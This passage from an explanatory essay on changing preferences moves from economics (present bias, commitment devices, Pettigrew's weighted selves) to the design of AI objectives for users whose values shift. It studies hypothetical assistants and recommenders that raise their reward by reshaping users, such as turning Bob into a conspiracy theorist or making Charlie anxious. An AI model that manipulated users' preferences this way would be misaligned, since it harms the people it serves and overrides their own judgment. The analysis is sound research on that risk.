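| Monday | ½ × (−6 + 10) = 2 |
| Tuesday | −6 + ½ × 10 = −1 |

On Monday, the person wants to exercise on Tuesday, but on Tuesday they would rather nap and exercise on Wednesday. They have learned nothing new, and they like naps and good health as much as before. When δ is 1, this reversal happens whenever the cost is less than the benefit but more than β times the benefit. An exponential discounter with β = 1 and δ = 0.9 would value the workout at 2.7 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, and would exercise as planned.

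Estimates of β vary with what people are choosing. Ericson and Laibson cite 0.51 from data on saving and credit-card debt, about 0.8 from experiments with tedious tasks, and around 0.9 for immediate payments of money. They also describe other causes of similar choices. For example, people may insist on a reward now because they doubt that a promised one will arrive. Ericson and Laibson therefore prefer the term "present-focused", since "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake.

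### Three ways to deal with a later self

Strotz described three kinds of planner. Suppose a leaking roof takes 10 units of effort to mend today, 15 tomorrow and 24 on the third day, the last chance before a storm. With β = ½ and δ = 1, the owner gives effort on any later day half the weight of effort today.

| Planner | What the owner thinks on day 1 | Mends the roof on | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
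| Doesn't foresee the change | Tomorrow's 15 feels like 7.5, so I'll do it tomorrow | Day 3 | 24 |
| Foresees it and plans around it | Tomorrow I'd put it off until day 3, which feels like 12, so I'll do it now | Day 1 | 10 |
| Binds the later self | I'll give a friend money that I lose unless I do it tomorrow | Day 2 | 15 |

Economists call the first planner naive and the second sophisticated. The naive planner postpones again on day 2, when 15 units of immediate effort look worse than half of 24. The same difference separates the AI agents described earlier that ignore changes in their reward function from those that foresee them.

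The owner who binds the later self gets the outcome the day-1 self likes best, but puts in more effort than the owner who plans around the problem. A commitment serves the preferences of the self who makes it, and that self can be present-biased too.

Real people seem to fall between the first two types. In a study by Wong that Ericson and Laibson review, students predicted that they would start preparing for an exam about 2.5 days later than they thought ideal. They started about 2 days later than they had predicted. People also predict others' procrastination much better than their own.

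### Successive selves as players in a game

Strotz's account of the second planner contained an error. He thought that such a person would replace their true weights with exponential ones that fall at the true weights' current rate, then follow the best plan by those weights. Tyson credits Pollak with demonstrating the error in 1968.

Strotz had each self decide how to spread a fixed amount over a moment, holding consumption at all other times constant. But a self who consumes less now leaves more for later selves, and must predict what they will do with it. Economists therefore came to treat the person as a series of players, each of whom controls one period. Laibson looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which, whatever has happened so far, each self's choice is best given how later selves would respond. One finds it by working backwards from the last self, as the sophisticated roof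 owner did.

A savings example shows the difference. Suppose someone has 100 units to spend over three days. Each day's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent that day, β is again ½, and δ is 1.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that the day-1 self would like to enforce | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Plan by Strotz's rule | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Equilibrium between the three selves | 50 | 33 | 17 |

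On day 2, the person prefers to spend two-thirds of what is left. The day-1 self can't prevent this, but still does best by spending 50. Strotz's rule applies the steep short-run discount twice, once for each later day, so the person spends more on day 1 than their day-1 preferences favor.

A naive person would also spend 50, 33 and 17. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Pollak noticed that foresight makes no difference when utility is logarithmic. With other utility functions, foresight usually makes a difference, as it did for the roof.

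Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, point out that Strotz's consistent planning may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that a solution to the game needs stricter conditions than subgame perfection. Tyson makes the more practical complaint that economists gave little thought to whether people foresee their own changes before making this the standard assumption.

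### Commitment devices

Strotz arranged for his university to pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. Laibson's main example of such a commitment is an asset that pays off in the long run but can't quickly be turned into cash, such as a house or a pension. In his model, selling such an asset takes one period, so the self who decides to sell can't spend the money. More than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid. But, as Tyson objects, people also buy houses to live in, and employers and governments may have designed retirement plans to steer people who never asked for help.

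The model implies that a new option can make someone worse off. Laibson calculated how much compensation consumers would need if they became able to borrow instantly against their illiquid assets. The payment was 1.6% of output with a β of 0.8, 9% with a β of 0.6, and zero with a β of 1. The calculation leaves out emergencies, in which quick access to money is valuable.

Some people pay to limit their own future choices. In an experiment by Schilbach, about a third of the Indian rickshaw drivers gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week to receive certain payments only if they were sober. But Ericson and Laibson note that most participants in such experiments won't pay anything, and that businesses sell few products whose only purpose is commitment. Many people may not foresee their own inconsistency. Others may reasonably worry that their circumstances will change, which was also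 Strotz's explanation.

The law also limits commitment. American courts generally won't enforce a contract that fines someone for failing to save, because the other party has lost nothing.

### Ahab, Ulysses and the fox

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asks what other people should do when someone is in conflict with themselves. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which a whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg and a blacksmith approaches to seal the wound with a hot iron. Ahab begs the sailors to stop the blacksmith. They hold Ahab down instead, and he later shows no resentment. Schelling expects us to side with the sailors, even though Ahab understood what was at stake.

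Most changes in what people want involve no such conflict. A traveller who expects to want a late film tonight may book a hotel room with a television to provide for their later self. Another traveller who expects the same wish may ask for a room without one, to keep their later self from acting on it. Schelling thinks that in the ordinary case a person acts like a fair manager of their own changing moods. In a real conflict, different selves take turns being in charge, with no manager over them.

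Bystanders often find it easy to choose a side, as when they wake someone who is about to be late for work or stop a drunk friend from giving away all their money. But siding with the self who made the plan isn't always right. A person with anorexia may have a strict plan to eat less and want help keeping to it. Schelling also warns that people who think about these questions aren't impartial. He writes only when he is awake, so his writing doesn't represent the self who would rather stay in bed.

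The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the best-known example of self-binding. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Elster considers this a rational way to handle a predictable lapse in rationality.

Elster's work on adaptive preferences, *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes a different kind of change. A fox that can't reach some grapes comes to believe they are sour. Its preferences have adjusted to its options without it deciding to change them. The fox is closer to Bob than Ulysses is, because its view of the grapes themselves has changed. It also couldn't have bound itself in advance, as Ulysses did, because it didn't see the change coming. Similarly, if a recommender stopped showing someone concerts and they stopped wanting to go to any,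 they might give it excellent ratings.

### The planning self or the acting self?

Economists usually judge whether a present-biased person is better off by the person's long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1. By this standard, the person should go to the gym, and the owner should mend the roof on day 1. The usual defence is that long-run preferences persist. In the workout example, the Monday and Tuesday selves agree that a workout on Friday is worth 2. Only the Friday self disagrees, but that self has to do the exercise.

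An alternative is to treat each self as a separate person and call an outcome better only if it makes at least one self better off and none worse off. This is the multi-self Pareto criterion. If we assume that effort no longer matters to anyone once it is in the past, the roof repair costs the three selves these amounts:

| Day of repair | Day-1 self | Day-2 self | Day-3 self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
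| Day 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

All three selves do better with a repair on day 1 than on day 3, so the criterion rules out the naive owner's result. It doesn't rank day 1 against day 2, because the first self prefers day 2 and the second prefers day 1.

Other economists disagree about how much weight to give people's choices. According to Ericson and Laibson, Bernheim and Rangel propose a standard that never overrules a person's choice, so it sometimes can't rank two outcomes. Beshears and colleagues reply that people can choose things that aren't in their interest.

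Time inconsistency isn't necessarily a sign of error, either. *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that a truly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being at every future date and is bound to be time inconsistent. If that is right, we can't dismiss the acting self merely because it departs from the plan.

Strotz doubted that the question had an answer. Economists often let a person's own choices set the standard, but he thought this made no sense for choices over time, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers in which, each year, the eldest controls the family's income and then dies. Nobody would assume that the eldest brother's wishes were the family's.

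He advised trusting people's decisions about the future as long as those decisions don't take effect soon. In the 1950s, he would have let a Mr. Smith divide his money between 1960 and 1970, but he worried about decisions that brought immediate pleasure and later harm.

### Do tastes change at all?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. Such explanations are too easy because one can invent a new taste to fit any behaviour, whereas researchers can check a change in prices, income or experience. Stigler and Becker applied this approach to addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

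Music is one of their examples. People who listen to a lot of good music come to enjoy it more. On Stigler and Becker's account, the listener always had the same taste for musical enjoyment, M, but has built up a stock of experience, S, that produces more enjoyment from each hour of listening:

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(hours of listening, S)

Z stands for everything else the person values. The stock S is a form of what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Someone who comes to love opera after years of attending has accumulated capital, and their underlying tastes have not changed.

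According to a critique in Mises Daily, this claim rules out changes of taste by definition. Anything we would ordinarily call a change of taste is treated as a change in capital, so no observation could count against the claim.

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a person's preferences change over time. In the savings example, the person spent 50, 33 and 17. Someone with unchanging tastes who always weights the three days 3, 2 and 1 would spend the same amounts. But only the first person would pay to enforce the plan of 50, 25 and 25, so a demand for commitment can reveal a conflict that isn't visible in spending. It isn't conclusive evidence of changing preferences, though. Ericson and Laibson describe models in which people with stable preferences pay to remove a temptation because resisting it is tiring.

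Stigler and Becker's approach would treat Bob's exposure to conspiracy content as capital and his conversion as an investment. Like real-time reward, it leaves out natural Bob's objection to what happens afterwards. The opera lover's earlier self probably had no such objection, so the same description does less harm in that case.

### From changing weights to changing tastes

Present-biased selves share the same utility function and disagree only about how much the present counts. Setting β, the present-bias parameter, to 1 removes that disagreement. It would not resolve Bob's conflict, because his selves disagree about every step, near or far. He therefore has no equivalent of the Monday self, who can judge Friday's workout without present bias because it is still days away.

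An assistant could use this difference to identify what kind of change has occurred. When Alice asks for fast food tonight, it could ask what she wants to eat next month. If she still wants healthy meals then, she is probably present-biased, and the economists' usual answer supports her original instruction. If she wants fast food next month too, her beliefs or values have changed. The test can't show whether the change was legitimate, because Alice would give the same answer whether the assistant had soothed away her worries or her doctor had withdrawn the diagnosis.

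Strotz's advice about timing also applies to AI assistants. An assistant could give more weight to instructions about next month than to those about the next ten minutes, and it could ask people to set their rules before they are tempted. Schelling's hotel example suggests also asking whether the person wants the assistant to satisfy their later wishes or resist them.

An assistant can also be a better commitment device than a rope or a pension. It can hold to a plan without being tempted, and it can allow for exceptions, such as a letter from Alice's doctor. This would partly address the worry about changing circumstances. But its reliability can also lead to reward lock-in. Ulysses needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens, and Ahab could judge the sailors' decision soon afterwards. Alice's instruction has no end date, so the assistant should probably ask her for one.

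The largest difference is that the assistant can cause the change. In Strotz's and Laibson's models, each new self arrives as time passes. An earlier self can limit what a later one can do but can't choose which later self will appear, whereas an AI system can, as in Bob's case. Commitments that bind only the person don't prevent this. Alice would also need to restrict the assistant, for example by telling it never to try to talk her out of her diet.

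## Combining the judgments of several selves

Most of the objectives above let one version of the person score each step. A designer could instead have several versions score the whole course of events, then either average their scores or act only where they agree. Both methods build on older work about how people should plan their lives when their values will change.

### Present aims and lifelong self-interest

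*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to charity once he retires. If he accepts, he can never reverse the decision. Fernando would like to accept, but he expects that after retiring he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed two theories that bear on Fernando's choice. According to present-aim theory, people should act on their current aims, without giving special weight to later ones, so Fernando should accept. According to self-interest theory, people should choose whatever makes their life go best overall, even if they now want something else. Carroll and colleagues compare present-aim theory to the initial-reward objective, possibly with re-planning. They find it harder to match self-interest theory to an objective, because someone must first specify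 what is best in the long run.

For Fernando, that could mean comparing the satisfaction of a man who cares most about charity with that of a man who cares most about his children. According to Carroll and colleagues, John Harsanyi was the first economist to study changes in preferences in depth, in 1953. He based welfare on what people say they prefer and assumed that we can compare a person's satisfaction before and after their tastes change. Suppose someone who used to love cheap wine now enjoys only expensive wine, but has the same income. We could conclude that the change has made them worse off only if we accept Harsanyi's assumption, because otherwise we know just what they prefer at each time.

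Parfit doubted that people could in practice evaluate a life from no particular moment, because every evaluation comes from someone at some time. Any method of combining the selves' judgments therefore needs a rule for who combines them.

### A weighted average of past, present and future

Pettigrew, who spent more than ten years unsure whether to adopt a child, gives this job to the present self. He treats a person as a collective of selves with different values, in which the present self decides on behalf of everyone, much as the head of an activist group decides for its members. Each self assigns a "local utility" to a whole possible history of the world. The person should then choose by "global utility", which is a weighted average:

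global utility of outcome o = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(o), summed over the selves i who exist in o

Here uᵢ(o) is the local utility that self i assigns to o, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person maximizes expected global utility, using their present beliefs.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this to two people deciding whether to adopt. The "happy parent" slightly prefers a child-free life now but would come to love being a parent. The "unhappy parent" slightly prefers parenthood now. After adopting, this person would value their life much less but still prefer it to one without the child.

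| | Local utility of child-free life | Local utility of parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

People who don't adopt keep their original values, so the global utility of staying child-free is 12 for the happy parent and 120 for the unhappy parent, whatever the weights. The global utility of adopting depends on how much weight the present self gets:

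| Weight on the present self | Happy parent: adopting (child-free is 12) | Unhappy parent: adopting (child-free is 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 128 |
| 95% | 14 | 122.2 |
| 75% | 38 | 99 |
| 50% | 68 | 70 |

Each person should follow their current preference only if the present self gets more than about 97% of the weight for the happy parent, or about 93% for the unhappy parent. With the 75% that Pettigrew uses, the happy parent should adopt and the unhappy parent should not, though each currently prefers the opposite.

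The same method gives Bob more protection than real-time reward does, provided natural Bob has enough weight. Suppose natural Bob has weight w in any course of events that includes both Bobs. Over three steps, constant exposure to conspiracy content scores

−300w + 300(1 − w) = 300 − 600w

and constant inaction scores 30. The system therefore converts Bob only if w is below 45%. This threshold is the same at every horizon, because natural Bob judges all the steps and not just those at which he is present.

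But that protection disappears if the designer gives every moment's self equal weight. Natural Bob is present at only the first of the three steps, so w is one-third and constant exposure scores 100, as it does under real-time reward. Natural Bob's weight shrinks further as the horizon gets longer.

### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew lets the present self set the weights, within limits. Every self should get some weight, because they are all parts of the same person. The exception is a self whose values the present self finds morally abhorrent. Someone who now objects strongly to eating meat, for example, can ignore the self who enjoyed it. Past selves may deserve extra weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present one.

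Future selves may deserve extra weight if a decision affects them most. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 this month for a trip to a high-speed theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love such a trip now, but his ninety-year-old self would have to go on it. Within these limits, people may treat their selves equally or favour those they identify with.

Natural Bob could use the exception to give influenced Bob no weight at all. Tired Diana probably wouldn't consider her energized self abhorrent, so the weights could differ between two cases that are mathematically identical in Carroll and colleagues' model. However, influenced Bob could find natural Bob's values just as abhorrent, so the exception protects natural Bob only if he sets the weights before the system changes him.

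An AI system would also have to learn the weights. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what the user says and has chosen in the past, and from what other people say and choose. Someone who doesn't recognize themselves in the parent they would become will probably give that parent little weight.

Many people have never set any weights. Pettigrew would allow a government to influence these people only if it had strong evidence of what weights they would choose if they thought about it. Without this limit, a government could shape its citizens' goals, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests the objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant people consult every day might have such power, and it would have an obvious reason to favour the selves who use the assistant most.

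Carroll and colleagues question whether local utilities and weights are separate. Natural Bob's −100 for each exposure may already reflect how little he values the satisfaction of a future conspiracy theorist. Giving influenced Bob a low weight as well would then count the same opinion twice. A designer could ask people to judge an outcome before considering what their other selves would think of it, but few could answer reliably.

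### When the weights change

People's weights can change along with their values. Suppose Fernando can cancel his donation after all, and that he always gives 75% of the weight to the self who is deciding. With invented numbers, his two selves might value the options like this:

| | Donating to charity | Leaving the money to his children |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando now | 10 | 4 |
| Fernando after retiring | 2 | 9 |
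| Weighted average when he signs up | 8 | 5.25 |
| Weighted average after he retires | 4 | 7.75 |

Suppose a person signs up for a scheme, then cancels. If the scheme charges a fee for each, he pays twice and ends up with the arrangement he started with. Carroll and colleagues raise this as a problem for weighted averages, because even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if a person reassesses them at every decision.

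Pettigrew argues that being open to such losses doesn't make someone irrational. He also denies that Fernando must take his later weights into account. When we choose for other people, we should consider their interests, but we needn't use the weights they would have used in our place. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of our other selves.

This may be a good defence of Fernando, but a designer still has to decide which weights an assistant should use. If the assistant always adopts the person's latest weights, it can stop protecting Bob once something else has converted him, because the influenced Bob will give more weight to his own preferences. The designer could instead fix the weights at the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, as long as nobody switches it off. But whoever fixes the weights is choosing between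 plans that are both consistent. If the younger Fernando gets 75% of the weight, the donation stands, whereas with equal weights the children's option wins from the start, by 6.5 to 6.

### Choosing an experience you can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has a more basic objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that both teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as what falling in love is like, and alter their core preferences. Paul argues that there is no rational basis for choosing such an experience. On this view, people who have never been parents cannot know what parenthood would be like for them, so they cannot arrive at a number like 128.

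One reply is to treat this ignorance like any other uncertainty. Suppose a future parent thinks they are equally likely to value parenthood at 128 or at 4, so the expected value is 66. If they now value parenthood at 8 and give their present self 75% of the weight, adopting scores 22.5, which is still more than 12.

They could base those probabilities on other parents' reports, but Paul objects that such reports don't teach them what it is like to be a parent. You can tell a blind person that green will be their favourite colour without teaching them what it is like to see green. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul remained unconvinced by Pettigrew's theory in a 2022 review.

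The objection applies differently to AI systems. A system with records of thousands of new parents might predict someone's later satisfaction better than the person could, so ignorance would be less of a problem. But the person would then be making one of the largest decisions of their life based on a forecast they couldn't check against their own understanding.

### Putting different selves on one scale

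Averaging works only if the selves' numbers share a scale. Pettigrew considers several ways to create one, including the zero-one rule, which gives every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1.

This rule reverses his verdicts on both parents. Under it, the happy parent assigns 1 to child-free life and 0 to parenthood before adopting, and the reverse afterwards. With 75% of the weight on the present self, adopting scores 0.25 and staying child-free scores 1. The unhappy parent assigns 1 to parenthood both before and after adopting, so adopting scores 1 and staying child-free scores 0.

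Pettigrew's verdicts therefore depend on how strongly each self values its life compared with how strongly the others value theirs, and we can't learn this from their separate rankings. We have good reason to want that information in the unhappy parent's case, where both selves prefer parenthood but one values its life at 12 instead of 120.

Using the same information can override agreement between selves that many people would want to respect. In the earlier example, both selves prefer inaction, but the influenced self's scores are 20 points higher. Giving each of the three moments equal weight then leads to the same policy as real-time reward, which is to influence the person twice.

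### Acting only where every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a method that needs no common scale. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if every self the person could reach rates it at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward when every step is scored using θ. Individual rationality comes from game theory, where it means that no party to a deal would do better by walking away.

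Inaction always passes this test, because no self rates inaction as worse than inaction. A designer who wants a useful system therefore needs a further condition. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD objective selects an unambiguously desirable policy that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy that passes the test is better for one self without being worse for another.

They illustrate it with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career or do nothing. It has only one step, and Taylor's possible selves rank the results like this:

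| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | Worst | Joint best | Joint best |
| Taylor as a cook | Worst | Best | Second |
| Taylor as a teacher | Worst | Second | Best |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about which policy is best. But all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so encouraging either one is unambiguously desirable. The two careers are therefore the only Pareto efficient options.

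ParetoUD doesn't choose between them. A system could toss a coin or favour whichever career earned its owner a commission, and Taylor would approve either way. Carroll and colleagues suggest dividing the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. This would help rank the remaining policies, but many measures of fairness would again require a common scale.

### Vetoes for selves who may never exist

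Bob's selves agree only on inaction. Each exposure to conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so he vetoes them all. Influenced Bob would accept any number of exposures, but his approval alone isn't enough, so the system does nothing. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he recovers at once. Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge to exercise.

Influenced Bob also has a veto. It makes no difference when the only alternative to inaction is showing him what he wants, but it can block a useful action. Suppose the system can also teach Bob to check sources, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. Suppose also that natural Bob values each lesson at 20 and inaction at 10, while influenced Bob values each lesson at −200 and inaction at −100.

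Natural Bob wants the lessons, but influenced Bob vetoes them, even if Bob has never believed a conspiracy theory and the system would never try to convert him. Influenced Bob counts as reachable only because the system could create him, so a self who would exist only through manipulation can block what natural Bob wants.

The designer could remove the veto by making the system unable to show conspiracy content. If the system had no other way to convert Bob, influenced Bob would no longer be reachable, and the lessons would pass. A more persuasive system would face more vetoes, because it could produce more kinds of people, and each has a veto however unlikely they are to ever exist.

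A designer could also exclude influenced Bob because manipulation created him. But the designer would then have to judge which influence is legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues designed the test to avoid that judgment. They acknowledge that the test may leave a system with nothing to do, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

Requiring every self to agree can also permit too much. ParetoUD recommends inaction for Bob, Diana, Derek and the news reader, but not for Charlie, whose assistant makes him anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units of water instead of one. Every possible Charlie rates this at least as high as doing nothing, even the anxious one, who is far less satisfied than the original Charlie was. The unhappy parent's selves also agree on a choice that lowers their satisfaction. An average could reflect that loss, but ParetoUD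 compares policies only within each self's own scores.

### Approval before and after a nudge

Philosophers and legal scholars have faced similar questions about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. A café might list its healthy dishes first, for example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes nudges that help people satisfy clear existing preferences from those that help them with self-control.

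On Pettigrew's reading, a nudge passes the test if the person would approve of it afterwards with full information, time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may have no unique answer when the nudge changes what the person values, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They think comparing people's welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable.

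People can also later approve of a clearly bad choice. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of cancer at around forty. In three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. She would therefore later approve of someone having nudged her not to wait.

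Requiring approval both before and after the nudge protects Deborah, who would object beforehand, but it allows a nudge that pushes the unhappy parent into adopting. Pettigrew therefore still requires both approvals but has the person base each one on global utility.

| Nudge | Approval afterwards | Approval before and after, by local utility | Approval before and after, by global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
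| Happy parent toward adopting | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Unhappy parent toward adopting | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Bob toward conspiracy content | Passes, if his new values survive reflection | Fails | Fails if natural Bob gives himself more than 45% of the weight |

The results for the two parents use Pettigrew's 75% weight on the present self. His test would let a government nudge the happy parent to adopt even though they currently prefer not to, which many people would consider a serious intrusion. He accepts this, but only if the government knows how the person weighs their selves or has strong evidence of how they would. He also thinks the government should nearly always use the person's own idea of what is rational.

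Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps, but they note that he uses global utility. The difference matters in the case of the unhappy parent, because both selves approve of the adoption when they judge it by their local utilities. Unambiguous desirability is also stricter than Pettigrew's test because it requires approval from every reachable self, not only from the person before and after a particular nudge.

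### What happens when nobody acts

Requiring a person's present and future selves to agree favors the status quo. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the book would disappoint her, and she would regret having written it. If she never writes it, she will keep her present standards and regret that she didn't. An assistant that needs approval from both her present self and the author she would become can't encourage her to write, because the author would object. But withholding encouragement doesn't spare her regret, since she will also regret not writing.

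Inaction's advantage is more worrying when somebody else is shaping the status quo. Suppose Bob's friends are turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system could show him evidence that they are wrong. If it does nothing, the friends will succeed. But if the converted Bob would rate being shown the evidence below inaction, he can veto it, and the friends get their way because they acted first.

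A weighted average gives inaction no such advantage. It scores Bob's conversion the same whether his friends or the system converts him, so showing him the evidence can win if natural Bob has enough weight. But the average also lacks a veto's protection. If natural Bob's weight is low enough, the system itself may convert him, however strongly he objects to the result.

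## Does every choice favour one temporal self?

A weighted average depends on its weights, and giving every self a veto favours whatever counts as doing nothing. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can design a system for a changing person without taking sides between that person's temporal selves. The argument for this conclusion, which draws mainly on Carroll and colleagues, has five steps:

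1. The selves a person could become disagree about which policy is best.
2. The system needs an objective anyway, and the objective must score every step.
3. Where the selves disagree, any way of scoring the steps sides with some of them against others.
4. Nothing in the formal problem determines which side is right.
5. The designer therefore makes a normative choice, meaning a judgment about whose evaluations ought to count, whether openly or not.

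The temporal selves don't always disagree. A household robot may never face a normatively ambiguous problem, and the argument applies only if it does. Some objectives also do more than score steps. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, for example, rule out some policies altogether. But a designer who uses them still has to decide what counts as inaction, so the argument can still hold if its second step is loosened.

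### Making the person part of the state

An engineer might reply that Bob's selves don't really disagree. He likes conspiracy content in one condition and dislikes it in another, much as people want soup when they are cold and salad when they are hot. If the state includes Bob's condition as well as the world's, a single reward function can cover every case.

For Bob, this function needs only four numbers, but his two selves propose different values for each. A designer could fill in the table in several ways:

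| Bob before the step, and what the system does | Natural Bob scores | Influenced Bob scores | Bob before the step scores | Bob after the step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, nothing | 10 | −100 | 10 | 10 |
| Natural, shows content | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Influenced, nothing | 10 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced, shows content | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each column is a proper reward function for the enlarged state. The system never shows the content under the first and always shows it under the second. Under the third, which is real-time reward, the system converts natural Bob only if at least three steps remain. Under the fourth, it converts him even if only one step remains. Enlarging the state lets the designer record a choice between the Bobs, but the designer still has to make that choice.

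The comparison with soup fails because people who are hot don't object to having soup on cold days. Their hot and cold selves accept the same rule, so one function is enough. Natural Bob, however, objects to seeing the content even at times when he would want it.

### An ordinary problem, once somebody has chosen

The theorem that any fixed objective U turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP might also seem to remove the difficulty. The new MDP's state includes the whole history, and the reward at the last step is U evaluated on that history.

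If Bob starts out natural and the system has two steps, the final payment depends on the objective:

| What the system does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing, then content | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Content, then nothing | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Content twice | −200 | 0 | 200 |

Each column defines an ordinary problem with one unambiguous reward function. The best policy is inaction in the first two and conversion in the third. An engineer who received only one column could not tell from it that Bob's selves had disagreed.

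Researchers who build agents with several goals take a similar step when they combine the goals into a single score, and they recognize that this involves a value judgment. When the agent serves a person who changes over time, its actions also affect which selves come to exist.

Designers can easily make this judgment without stating it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 value-alignment papers, chosen partly by how often they are cited. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The survey didn't check whether researchers had specified which moment's preferences they meant, but those who leave "values" undefined are unlikely to have settled that question.

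### Could one judge be right?

The fourth step would fail if each person had a true reward function that settled such disagreements. A designer could then use privileged reward, in which one chosen judge, θ*, scores every step:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*), summed over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

The judge doesn't have to be anyone the person could become. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who is omniscient, and Richard Brandt later described one who is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that advanced AI should aim for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but a designer could apply the idea to one person.

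This is a serious reply, because an ideal judge might overrule both of Bob's selves, and the system would then favour neither. However, the designer would still have to choose an idealization and find out what the judge would want. Nobody can make Bob omniscient and ask him, so the system would have to infer the judge's preferences from what Bob says and does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't provide the answer. They treat a person's behaviour, π, as the product of a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions:

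p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose Bob watches conspiracy content every evening. We could explain this in at least three ways:

- He loves the content and chooses what he likes most.
- He hates the content and chooses what he likes least.
- He has no preferences at all and would do the same whatever he wanted.

All three explanations fit everything Bob does, so watching him for longer won't show which is right. Whatever policy an AI adopts, some reward function that fits his behaviour would make the policy fall short by at least half the largest possible amount.

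Choosing the simplest explanation, which is how researchers usually resolve such ambiguity, doesn't work here. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that a person seeks what they hate, makes the explanation hardly any more complex. Crude explanations like the three above are also simpler than a realistic account of someone's biases. The argument depends on a reasonable measure of simplicity, since one could design a programming language in which the realistic account was the shortest.

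Armstrong and Mindermann considered a person with one fixed reward function. If the person's preferences can also change, we could explain what Bob watches after being influenced as either a new preference or a failure to act on his old one. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes the same difficulty with real people, whose moral preferences shifted. Whether an AI should follow such a shift depends on why it happened, which the researchers found hard to establish for individuals, even from choices collected over time.

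None of this proves that true reward functions don't exist. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions that observation can't supply. People share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Such assumptions could rule out the idea that Bob hates everything he chooses. But assuming that he thinks more clearly before seeing the content than afterwards would already favour natural Bob.

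Even choosing the right self as judge wouldn't prevent harmful influence. If a designer decides that Derek's ambitious self is the right judge of his life, the assistant still pushes him into the poetry he comes to hate.

### Diana has Bob's numbers

The clearest support for the fourth step comes from Diana, whose case is mathematically identical to Bob's. An objective based only on this shared structure cannot both keep the content from converting natural Bob and get tired Diana off the couch to exercise.

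Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana. Even if they are right, no such objective can produce both results. Carroll and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability, because we can't identify the correct answer, if there is one, from the model's structure.

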